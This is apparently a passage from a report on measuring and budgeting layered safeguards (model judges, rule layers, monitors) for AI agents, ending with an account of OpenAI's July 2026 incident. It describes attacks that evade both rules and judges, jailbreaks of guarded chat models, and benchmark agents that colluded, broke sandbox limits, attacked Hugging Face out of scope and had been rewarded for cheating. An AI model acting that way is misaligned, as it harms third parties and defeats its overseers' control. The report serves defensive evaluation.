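GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges did so for 2 to 17 and the rule layer for 3. If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions (1.4%), by far the fewest of any judge. Counting reviews as misses raises its total to 55 (9.8%), which is typical of the judges.

The correct figure depends on what the reviewer does:

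miss rate = (harmful actions allowed + harmful actions escalated × share the reviewer approves) / all harmful actions.

GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 2.3% with a reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful requests, and 8.7% with one who refuses 13.6%, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

Five of Yang's conclusions depended on whether reviews counted as catches, and in all five GPT-5.5 looked better when they did. The clearest case is what to add to the three Anthropic judges.

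| | Reviews count as catches | Reviews count as misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions that all three Anthropic judges missed | 26 | 32 |
| Of these, caught by adding GPT-5.5 | 21 | 13 |
| Of these, caught by adding the rule layer | 22 | 28 |

GPT-5.5 and the rule layer look equally useful in one column, but the rule layer catches twice as many as GPT-5.5 in the other. The accounting also changed GPT-5.5's apparent accuracy, how closely its errors matched the other judges', the apparent benefit of a judge from another vendor, and how consistently a rule layer with a judge beat two judges on one set of cases.

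The main result held whether or not reviews were counted as misses. When they were, two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and a judge combined with the rule layer was worth 1.86 to 2.09. A company that has measured its reviewers' refusal rate can use the formula. Otherwise, it should report the results from both ways of counting.

### Limits of the result for rules and judges

Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but didn't establish that they are independent. Yang tested for independence with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that the rule layer misses an action the judge missed by the odds that it misses one the judge caught. The ratio is 1 if the misses are exactly independent, and Yang decided in advance to pass a pair if its ratio was reliably between 0.5 and 2. After Yang corrected for testing four pairs, none passed under either way of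 counting reviews. Three of the four had too few joint misses to pass even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1.

The rule layer's miss rate also varied by subject. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three sets of cases. The developers had used one of these sets to tune the rules, and had added rules when cases in the other exposed a gap. In the third set, which covers areas such as cloud accounts, software deployment and network traffic, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. Even if its errors are independent of the other layer's, a rule layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the harmful actions the other layer misses.

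Yang also has a conflict of interest. Yang's reference list shows that Yang wrote *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents the system that the rule layer comes from, so a finding that rules add more than another judge suits Yang. AgentTrust is open source, with a commercial licence on request, and all three sets of cases come from the same project. However, Yang reports the 52.9%, the useless cloud rules and seven conclusions withdrawn during the analysis, and has published every check's verdict on every action. The texts of the external cases are available only on request.

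Yang ran the rule layer and the three Anthropic judges on another team's collection of risky shell scripts. With reviews counted as misses, the rule layer missed 77% of 558 scripts and the judges missed 60 to 73%. On the scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. A judge's misses still overlapped less with the rule layer's than with another judge's, but a company that assumed independence would have underestimated how often both checks miss the same script.

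None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them and use the same text to try to mislead the judge. A score near 2 on fixed cases is therefore no evidence that the checks would stop an attacker who looks for actions that both miss.

Yang requested Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the substitution was visible only in the log field that names the model. It affected 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set and 32% in the set used for tuning, so comparing Opus across subjects would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches from the more common version, but dropped the plan because it would have kept only half of the harmful cases.

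When Yang repeated the experiment with fixed model versions, the gap between the two kinds of pair appeared again. Individual miss rates were much less stable. Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions in this run and 48 in an older one that used different instructions and a different batch size. The evidence for pairing a judge with a different kind of check is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular miss rate.

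### Seven safeguards around one chat model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a related problem with an attacker who does adapt. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and used automated attacks to make it answer 100 harmful requests that it should refuse. The safeguards included text filters, activation probes and a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies. The study separates three quantities that people often confuse:

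| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately and list the harmful requests that succeed | Do the same requests succeed against both? |
| Shared failure | Give both safeguards exactly the same text | Do both miss the same input? |
| Failure of the assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards together | What gets through in use? |

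Yang measured shared failure, meaning that safeguards fail on the same text. An experiment that attacks each safeguard separately uses different text each time, so it measures only shared vulnerability. Alotaibi and Ahmed say an earlier version of their own study confused the two.

The measure of shared vulnerability was the correlation between the lists of successful requests, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical lists. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values are not strong evidence of common weaknesses, because two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. The highest pair exceeded this by only 0.026, well within the uncertainty, so no pair's correlation was distinguishable from the one measured with no safeguards.

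Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation, which is consistent with the difficulty model of Eckhardt and Lee. The experiment therefore gives no basis for attributing the joint failures to any particular combination of safeguards, but it doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently.

In the test of shared failure, four of the seven safeguards let the model's own reply through for at least 770 of 800 attack prompts. Two of those four had a correlation of 1 because neither ever blocked anything. Before interpreting an overlap in failures, a company should compare each check's results with those from using no check.

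Attacks on the combined safeguards gave the most useful warning. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57.3% of the attacks, although tests of each safeguard alone had predicted 47.3%. The best of the six let through 64.7% by itself, so combining them gave less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

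Combining the safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Of 100 such requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, but the full stack of seven refused 83. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model generates its reply, which changes the text the others act on. Gates that only return a decision on a tool call should interact less, but a scanner that adds a warning to the agent's prompt, as Claude Code's does, could affect other checks in this way.

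The guard model did nearly all the blocking, letting through 3% of attacks. It let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, so a miss rate measured against one attacker may be a poor predictor of the miss rate against another.

These experiments used single requests to small, fairly old models, so the percentages don't carry over to an agent's tool calls. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack succeeded too rarely to compare the pairs, but the six safeguards together again did worse than their separate results predicted, letting through 6.3% instead of 1.3%. The results neither confirm nor refute Yang's finding about rules, because the only safeguard that used no model blocked almost nothing on Vicuna.

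### What a change of vendor buys

Companies often try to make a second judge independent by buying it from another vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this helps, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

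This agreement was only 2.2 percentage points higher between models from the same company on the first set, and 6.6 points higher on the second, after allowing for the models' accuracy and, on the second set, features such as their architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A company that replaces a weak judge with a strong one from another company may therefore gain accuracy but little independence.

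*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers and correcting for the agreement that accurate models reach by chance. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Ghanem describes this risk when one model checks another's work.

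The pattern extends beyond general-knowledge questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

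Adding still more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

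Adding more similar judges can't raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. (This number describes votes and isn't comparable with Yang's equivalent layers.) The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People also often disagreed about these sentences, so ambiguous questions may partly explain the models' shared errors.

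*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even worse result for voting. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

The gates' decisions aren't combined by vote, so a weak judge can't outvote a good one. But it can still add cost and false alarms while catching very little.

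Yang provides the most direct evidence about gates. On 431 harmful actions, GPT-5.5 and a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were equivalent to 1.26 independent layers, with reviews counted as misses. Pairs of Anthropic judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.32 layers on the full set. The DeepSeek judge and the rule layer were equivalent to 1.83. In that test, combining different mechanisms added most of a second layer, while using judges from different vendors added practically no independence.

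A second vendor may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping a judge available during one provider's outage. It is also probably better than a second copy of the same model, since Nogueira and colleagues found that voting helped least when all the programs came from one model. Ghanem adds that two models can share more than their training data. If the company gives both judges the same instructions and retrieved documents, a planted instruction or a configuration mistake can mislead both, even if different vendors made the judges.

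### A test for the operations company

The company can measure its own stack in six steps:

1. Write harmful and harmless cases for each domain, such as deletions, outgoing replies, deployments and restarts. Don't reuse cases that somebody consulted when writing the rules.
2. Decide beforehand what counts as a stop, including how to count reviews and timeouts.
3. Run every check on every case, even after another check has refused it. Give each check the inputs it would have in use, and log the model version that answered.
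4. For each domain, count the misses of each check and the joint misses of each pair and of the whole stack. Compare each joint count with the number that independence predicts.
5. Add harmful calls that the agent itself has proposed, and compare each judge's miss rate on them with its miss rate on the written cases.
6. Run the assembled stack on all the cases, because the checks may affect one another.

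The choice of cases largely determines what the test can find. If people label cases by reading only the text of each command, they will probably mark the deletion of old session records as harmless, and every check that allows it will appear correct. The company should run such commands on a copy of the database and label them by their results.

The inputs also have to match normal use. When Yang had the judges assess 100 actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, 10 to 16% of their verdicts changed.

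Ghanem proposes dividing the judge's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If the judge misses 25% of the agent's harmful calls but only 10% of the independently written cases, the ratio is 2.5, which means the judge shares some of the agent's blind spots.

An overall miss rate needs to weight each domain by how often its harmful events occur. Suppose the stack misses 1% of harmful deletions and 20% of harmful replies. A test with equal numbers of each would give an overall rate of 10.5%. But in the company's table of faults, lost orders and wiped databases cause four harmful events a month, and leaked data causes 0.5. Weighted this way, the overall rate is (4 × 1% + 0.5 × 20%) / 4.5, or about 3.1%. The company should also keep the separate rates so it can see that the stack needs work on harmful replies.

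Each rate also needs a confidence interval. Opus and the rule layer both missed 7 of Yang's 560 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 2.6% (at 95% confidence). The two judges both missed 29, which is compatible with a rate between about 3.5% and 7%. These ranges don't overlap, so 560 cases were enough to show that the rule layer was the better partner for Opus. The predicted number of incidents is still imprecise, ranging from 0.6 to 3.1 a year for the operations agent with Opus and the rule layer.

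Two checks may sometimes fail together even if a test finds no joint misses. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate after n cases without one is about 3/n. On the set used to tune the rules, Yang found no action that both the rule layer and the judge missed, whichever judge was used. But that set has only 129 harmful actions, so the upper limit is about 2.3%.

To show that a joint miss rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses. A single joint miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 cases. Even a stack with a true rate of 0.05%, half the target, would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a joint miss.

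The cases must also differ substantially from each other. If the company wrote ten trivial variations of each of 300 cases, and the checks treated all ten alike, the 3,000 cases would provide only about as much information as 300. Waiting for 3,000 real cases isn't practical, because the agent proposes only ten harmful calls a month and would take 25 years to produce them.

A set of 300 varied cases is a more realistic start. If no case gets past both gates, the test would show a joint miss rate below 1%, or at most about one serious incident a year if the cases resemble the agent's real errors. The test would also quickly expose a redundant gate. Suppose the existing gate misses 30 of the 300 cases and the new one misses 15 of those 30. If the gates failed independently, the new one would be expected to miss only three of them, so the company should look for a different kind of check.

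## Dividing a limited budget among the layers

Suppose the operations company finds a second gate that catches half of what its first gate misses. Spending the same money elsewhere might prevent more harm. To decide whether to buy the gate, the company has to estimate how much each possible addition would reduce the expected loss, given the checks it already has, and what each would cost to run.

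### How much one component matters

Reliability engineers use Birnbaum importance to find the component most worth improving. It is the change in a system's failure probability for each unit of change in one component's failure probability, while the other components stay the same. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, gives two equivalent ways to calculate it. If Q is the system's failure probability and qᵢ is component i's, then

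importance of component i = ∂Q/∂qᵢ = (Q if component i has failed) − (Q if component i works).

The least reliable part has the highest importance in a series system, while the most reliable part has the highest importance in a parallel system. Suppose one gate misses 10% of harmful calls and another misses 80%, with independent errors, so that together they miss 8%. The better gate's importance is 0.8 and the worse gate's is 0.1, so lowering the better gate's miss rate by one percentage point would lower the joint miss rate by 0.8 points, eight times as much as the same change to the worse gate.

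The company should divide each gate's importance by the cost of a one-point improvement and start with the gate that has the higher result. That won't always be the better gate. One point is a tenth of the better gate's misses but only an eightieth of the worse gate's, so it is probably much harder to gain at the better gate. Halving either gate's miss rate would halve the joint rate.

Rausand warns that the definition doesn't work when components can fail from a common cause. A company whose checks miss some of the same actions should instead calculate the expected loss with and without each addition, using measured joint miss rates.

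The measure also helps a company decide which quantities to estimate carefully. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, finding which of them affect the result most, and spending most of the effort on better data for those.

### Duplicating the parts or the whole

A gate also has to be running when the agent needs it. Suppose it depends on two services, a language model that reads the command and a database connection that counts the rows. If each works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the gate works 81% of the time.

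The company could build a second complete gate, with its own model and its own connection. At least one gate would then work with probability

1 − (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.964.

Or it could buy the same components but let either model use either connection. The gate would then work as long as one model and one connection did, which has probability

(1 − 0.1²)² ≈ 0.980.

Duplicating the parts instead of the complete gate cuts the time without a working gate from 3.6% to 2.0%. The difference comes from cases such as when the first gate's model and the second gate's connection both fail. Neither complete gate works, but the surviving model and connection could still work together.

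*Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems* (You and Li, 2025) proves that duplicating the parts is at least as good as duplicating the whole system, even when the components' lifetimes depend on one another. This holds in the example because whenever one complete gate works, there is a working model and a working connection, so the interchangeable arrangement works too.

Shared faults can still eliminate the advantage. If both connections lead to the same database server, they fail together, and either arrangement works only when the server is up and at least one model is working. The probability is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, for both arrangements. Duplicating the whole gate can even be more reliable if that is the only way to get independent copies. For instance, a vendor might sell a complete second gate that reads a separate copy of the database, and if it failed independently of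 the first, the probability would return to 0.964.

The interchangeable arrangement also needs software to switch between components. If that software works less than about 98.3% of the time, two complete gates are more reliable.

### How chemical plants credit a layer

Chemical companies face a similar decision when they consider adding an alarm, a relief valve or an automatic shutdown. Many use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to assess one cause and one consequence at a time. An analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, multiplies that by each layer's probability of failure, and compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate.

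Suppose a stuck gauge would overfill a tank once in ten years. If the operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 100, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. Analysts usually work in powers of ten, so they can just add the exponents, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The reliability of the multiplication depends on the rules for which layers to include. *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives three conditions: a layer must prevent the consequence when it works as designed, it must be independent of the cause and of the other layers, and it must be auditable. The consultancy Primatech adds that a safeguard may qualify for one scenario but not for another. For example, the operations company's count of affected orders would qualify as protection against lost orders but not against a leak of customer data.

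*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes how companies break the method's rules. Bridges and Dowell are among the method's originators. One common mistake is to leave out part of a layer when estimating how often it fails. A pressure relief valve can't work if someone has closed a second valve on the same pipe. In several companies' studies, the relief valve itself failed on 0.1 to 2% of demands, while the chance that someone had left the other valve closed was about 1 to 4%, even when it was tagged to stay open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidelines therefore assumed that such a relief valve fails one time in ten, until the plant proves that it does better or installs something more reliable.

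The same mistake is easy to make with a model judge. If the judge misses 10.5% of harmful calls when it runs, and a changed setting turns it off for 5% of calls, it misses about 15% of them overall.

An analyst may also count each work group only once in a scenario. Two engineers on the same shift would therefore count as one layer, however carefully each reads the request. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA doesn't apply if layers aren't independent, and that the analyst then needs a method that models the shared failures. For two judges, the simplest substitute is to measure how often both miss the same case.

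Independence also matters for the conditions behind an accident. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston that freezes only if its electric heating fails during freezing weather. If the power fails once a year and the city has one freezing week a year, treating the two as independent gives a frozen pipe about once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes some power failures, so the pipe would freeze more often than that.

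A company must also be able to justify the failure rate it uses, maintain the layer well enough to achieve that rate, and keep test records. A plant's own bad test results override a good figure from a handbook. By this standard, the operations company could use a published miss rate in a first plan, but it couldn't count on the judge to achieve that rate until it had tested the judge on its own cases.

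Some of LOPA's originators expected companies to use it for 1 to 5% of the accident scenarios they identified, but many companies now use it for all of them. Bridges and colleagues say the extra effort isn't justified for about 95% of scenarios. They also blame analysts who specify a new automatic shutdown without first asking whether the risk is already tolerable or whether something else would reduce it better. The surplus shutdown systems stop plants unnecessarily, and restarting a plant is itself dangerous. The three engineers base these claims on their consulting experience and cite no study for the 95% figure.

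LOPA is most useful to the operations company for checking that enough layers protect against a disaster. It is too coarse for ranking small improvements because it hardly reflects changes smaller than a factor of ten. A judge that misses about one harmful call in ten counts as one factor of ten, but a second judge that only halves the remaining misses doesn't count as another.

### Ranking three additions for the operations agent

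To rank improvements, the company can group the agent's ten harmful proposals a month by what would stop them. Four use powers the agent doesn't need, such as the administrator's account someone lent it. Three break a rule the company could write down, such as a ban on sending a customer's records to anyone else. The other three are permitted but wrong, such as a deletion with the month entered as June instead of January.

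The company already has one model judge. It can afford one more measure: adding a second judge, adding a set of rules, or removing the powers the agent doesn't need. Every figure in the table is an assumption, and the losses are in arbitrary units. Here, these simpler figures replace the dollar figures from the earlier table of three faults.

| Assumed input | Needless power | Breaks a writable rule | Permitted but wrong |
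|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful proposals a month | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from each one that runs | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Missed by one judge | 10.5% | 10.5% | 30% |
| Missed by both judges | 5.2% | 5.2% | 20% |
| Missed by the rules, independently of the judges | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Left after removing the needless powers | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Yang measured the 10.5% and 5.2% rates for Opus and Haiku on written test cases, so applying them to this agent is also an assumption. The 30% and 20% are guesses. They are higher because a judge can't recognise a permitted action as wrong unless it knows what the person wanted.

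With one judge, the expected monthly loss is

4 × 100 × 0.105 + 3 × 20 × 0.105 + 3 × 5 × 0.30 = 42 + 6.3 + 4.5 = 52.8.

Repeating the calculation for each addition gives these results:

| Added to the first judge | Harmful actions that run each month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1.64 | 52.8 |
| Second judge | 0.96 | 26.9 |
| Removal of needless powers | 1.22 | 10.8 |
| Rules | 1.35 | 47.1 |

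Removing the needless powers prevents much more loss than the second judge does, although it stops fewer harmful actions. Each action it stops would cause a loss of 100, while nearly half of the additional actions the second judge stops are permitted but wrong, and those cause a loss of only 5 each. If the company compared the options only by the number of harmful actions stopped, it would choose the second judge, which stops the most.

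The company then has to recalculate the savings before choosing the next addition. At the start, adding the second judge would have saved 25.9, and adding the rules 5.7. However, 21.2 of that 25.9 came from actions that use needless powers, which can't happen now that those powers are gone. Adding the rules now brings the loss down to 5.1, while adding the second judge brings it down to 6.1. A company that bought the top two items on its original list would therefore have the wrong pair.

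Once the powers are gone and the rules are in place, the remaining loss is 5.1, of which permitted but wrong actions cause 4.5. A second judge would reduce the total to about 3.3, assuming that the rules' errors are independent of both judges' errors. The company could instead keep a copy of deleted rows for 30 days. If this reduced the average loss from a permitted but wrong action from 5 to 1, the total would fall to about 1.5, although just as many wrong actions would run.

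Choosing the best single addition at each step can miss two measures that help only when combined. For example, rules in a file that the agent can edit may add little protection until someone moves the file out of the agent's reach, and moving the file does nothing without the rules. The company should treat such a pair as one option. With only three options, it could also evaluate all eight combinations.

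### Where the order changes

Removing the powers is a fairly safe first choice, because the loss from each of those actions would have to fall from 100 to 22.5 before the second judge did as well. The table assumes that removal stops all four actions, although the agent might find another tool that does the same job. Removal would still rank first if it stopped only 62% of the actions.

The choice of what to add next is much less certain and depends heavily on the rules' miss rate, r. With the powers gone and the rules in place, the loss is 6.3r + 4.5, compared with 6.12 for the second judge, so the rules are the better choice if r is below about 26%. Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% overall, which would give a loss of 5.3 and still put the rules first. It missed 52.9% on unfamiliar subjects, which would raise the loss to 7.8 and favor the second judge.

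The company should therefore test a draft of the rules on its own cases before deciding. Refining the estimate of 100 for needless powers would waste effort, because no plausible value would change the decision.

The ranking also depends on the guesses about permitted but wrong actions. The second judge would move ahead of the rules if the two judges together missed less than 13.4% of these actions instead of the assumed 20%, or if each action cost more than 8.3 instead of the assumed 5.

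### What each addition costs

So far, the ranking treats the three additions as equally expensive. To compare the savings with the costs, suppose one unit of loss is $100 and staff time costs $60 an hour. All the inputs below are again assumed. The last two columns are alternatives, each for a company that has already removed the needless powers.

| Each month | Remove needless powers | Then add rules | Then add a second judge |
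|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms, at 2 minutes each | None | 40 ($80) | 80 ($160) |
| Harmless jobs blocked and done by hand, at 30 minutes each | 5 ($150) | 2 ($60) | 1 ($30) |
| Delay, at $5 for each hour the agent waits | None | None | 11 hours ($55) |
| Model fees, at 1 cent a call | None | None | $200 |
| Upkeep | 2 hours ($120) | 4 hours ($240) | 2 hours ($120) |
| Total cost | $270 | $380 | $565 |
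| Loss prevented | $4,200 | $567 | $468 |
| Net benefit | $3,930 | $187 | −$97 |

The second judge now costs more than it saves. Before the company removed the powers, the same judge would have prevented almost $2,600 of loss a month and easily paid for itself. A check can therefore stop being worth its cost when something else improves, so the company should recalculate the value of its old checks too. The first judge is still worth its cost, because without it the loss after the other two additions would rise from 5.1 to 21 units, or by about $1,590 a month.

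False alarms are the cost most likely to change the answer. The rules break even at about 133 false alarms a month, or 0.7% of the agent's harmless calls. The table's figure of 40 is plausible for a few narrow rules tested on last month's calls. But Yang's general-purpose rule layer wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. At that rate, the company would get almost 1,400 false alarms a month and spend about $2,800 reviewing them, roughly five times the loss the rules prevent.

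The company can often reduce costs by checking fewer calls. Suppose the second judge read only the 1,440 riskiest calls each month. Its total cost would fall to about $180, most of it upkeep. If those calls included all the harmful ones, the judge would still prevent $468 of loss, for a net benefit of $288. That is more than the rules' $187, so the order changes again. In practice, the saving would be smaller, because some harmful calls would look safe and the riskier calls would probably cause more false alarms.

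When work is blocked, engineers are also tempted to restore the power permanently, a risk the table leaves out. The company should have a quick way to grant access for one job, and it should count how often people use it.

A check can also introduce faults. Suppose the gates fail closed and two judges, each available 99.5% of the time, must both approve a call. The agent can then work only about 99.0% of the time, losing about 7.2 hours a month instead of the 3.6 it would lose with one judge. The company could let one judge decide alone while the other is down, but then only one judge would check those calls.

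Some of these faults do direct harm. For example, a faulty rule might keep an engineer from restarting the payment server. The database connection that a gate uses to count rows also adds another credential that someone could steal. If the new rules caused one $2,000 accident a year, the average cost would be $167 a month, which would reduce their net benefit to $20 a month.

### Published defences follow published attacks

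A company looking for more checks will probably consult the research literature, which offers much more choice for some threats than for others. Chu mapped 15 classes of published defence onto a grid of 28 cells, seven of which have no defence. The grid combines seven layers of an agent and its surroundings with four kinds of threat: those that act at once, within one session, across sessions, or through slow drift and hidden triggers.

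| Layer in Chu's map | Threats with no published defence |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | Within one session; across sessions; slow or hidden |
| Tool execution | Slow or hidden |
| Coordination between agents | Slow or hidden |
| Suppliers of tools and models | Across sessions; slow or hidden |

The cell for immediate attacks on tool execution, which include most prompt injection, has four classes of defence, more than any other cell. Defences are scarcer where there is less research. Six of the grid's 28 cells (21%) cover slow or cross-session threats to coordination, suppliers and governance, but they contain only 9 of Chu's 144 assignments of papers to cells (about 6%). Three of these six cells have no defence, compared with 4 of the other 22. Chu considers the threats in these six cells the most severe and concludes that defence research follows attack research rather than severity.

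The pattern has an important exception. Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven empty cells, but the survey's own count also puts six papers on attacks in a fourth. That cell covers backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone trains into a model and that stay hidden until a trigger appears. Although the map shows no defence in this cell, the survey recommends several elsewhere, including checks on where a model came from, so the gap may partly reflect how Chu classified the papers.

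One person did the classifying, and the map records what each defence is claimed to cover, without testing whether it works. It also leaves out controls that companies use but haven't published. These limits make the exact number of empty cells uncertain. The broader pattern is more believable, because researchers usually need an example of an attack before they can test a defence against it.

The literature is also a poor guide to false alarms because, according to Chu, most published evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not how often it flags harmless work. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a false-alarm rate of 40%. Such a defence would flag about 8,000 of the operations agent's harmless calls every month.

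An empty cell on the map is a reason to ask whether that kind of fault could happen and how much damage it would do. If the likely damage is large and no defence exists, the company can still reduce its exposure, for instance by clearing the agent's long-term memory after each ticket or by having someone review the changes to an outside tool before accepting a new version.

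## Testing the checks in operation and auditing them after an incident

A budget based on measured miss rates is valid only if the checks keep working as they did in the test. But a gate can stop working without anyone noticing, because nobody complains when it lets everything through. The operations company therefore needs to test the running system routinely and, after an incident, be able to find out which checks failed.

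### Planting harmful actions

The simplest routine test is to send a harmful call along the same path as the agent's real calls. The call must do no damage if it gets through. For example, the company could put a decoy sessions table with linked decoy orders in the live database, then file a ticket asking the agent to clear old sessions from the decoy table.

A test on written cases shows whether a check makes the right decision. Planting a test action in the running system also shows whether the check is switched on, whether its alert reaches someone, and whether the agent then stops. The people who respond to alerts shouldn't know a test is coming.

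| What happens to the planted action | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The gate refuses it and someone gets the alert in time | The whole chain works for this kind of action |
| The gate refuses it but nobody gets the alert | An agent could keep trying without anyone noticing |
| A monitor raises an alarm but the agent carries on | The stop mechanism is broken, or staff don't know when to use it |
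| It runs and a check has logged "allow" | The check misjudged it |
| It runs and no check has logged a verdict | The gate is off, or the action took a route around it |

The interval between tests determines how long a dead gate goes unnoticed. Suppose a gate silently stops working once a year on average, at a random moment. With monthly tests, the fault lasts half a month on average before a test reveals it, so the gate is out of action for about

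1 failure a year × ½ × 1/12 of a year = 1/24 of the time, or 4.2%.

A gate that misses 10% of harmful calls when it works would then miss 4.2% + 95.8% × 10%, or about 13.8%, in operation. With daily tests, it would miss about 10.1%. The company should vary the planted actions, because a test that always uses a deletion can't detect a failure of the gate on outgoing replies.

Past incidents are a good source of actions to plant. IT Brief reports that OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour against its new session monitor, including a case in which a model found a resource missing and tried to log in to other machines running under its owner's name.

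### Switching checks off and breaking them

In a safe copy of its systems, the company can switch off one check at a time and repeat the same planted actions. Suppose it plants 100 and gets these invented results:

| Checks switched off | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---:|
| None | 3 |
| Row count | 22 |
| Model judge | 9 |
| Rules | 3 |
| Model judge and rules | 24 |

The row count matters most here, because 19 more actions run without it. Switching off only the rules lets no more actions run, because the judge catches everything they would have caught. But when the judge is off, the rules stop 15 actions that would otherwise run, so they are a backup for the judge. The company would discover this only by switching off both. If switching off one check also stops another from working, the two share a dependency that the designers overlooked.

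A different test shows whether a gate fails closed. The company breaks the gate in several ways and sends a harmful call each time:

- Stop the service that runs the check.
- Make the check answer after its time limit.
- Return an empty or garbled verdict.
- Cancel the credential that the check uses to read the database.

The gate should refuse the call and alert someone in every case. If the call runs, the control layer is treating a missing answer or an error as permission. Late answers need particular attention. The loop may release the action when the time limit passes and then log the refusal that arrives a second later, so the gate would appear to have worked.

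After each fault, the company should restore the check and confirm that harmless work resumes by itself. If an engineer has to edit the check's settings to get the agent running again, somebody will eventually leave the check off.

Monitors need a different version of this test, since a monitor that has failed is as silent as one that has found no problems. A monitor can send a signal every minute to a separate system, which raises an alarm when the signals stop. The company should also trigger the automatic stop regularly and confirm that the agent's calls stop.

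### What to repeat after a change

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from a change to a system nobody thought mattered for security. The company should therefore run all the tests on a schedule and the relevant ones after each change.

| Change | Tests to repeat first | What a worse result would mean |
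|---|---|---|
| Core model | Planted actions, especially for reasoning monitors | The new model makes different errors or writes down less |
| Prompt or standing instructions | Planted tickets | The old wording was preventing some harmful proposals |
| Tool, network or shared service | Search for unlisted effect paths | The change opened a route around a gate |
| Policy or gate software | Planted actions and broken checks | The new version allows too much or fails open |

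The search for unlisted paths should include services the agent is allowed to use. A test that only confirms that direct internet connections fail would have missed the routes OpenAI's agents took in July and September 2026.

### The July 2026 incident, layer by layer

After an incident, an auditor can ask the same questions about every check. Was it on the path the agent took? Was it running? Did it have the necessary information? What was its verdict, and did anyone act on it?

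There is enough published detail about OpenAI's incident to try this. The company was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared information, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI's report describes its systems and its response. The best outside source on the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say the account notes any important removal.

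About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The instructions limited agents to the intended vulnerability, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Some refused to take part, but most of those that encountered the attack joined in. Training had made joining in more likely, because some agents had earned rewards by cheating.

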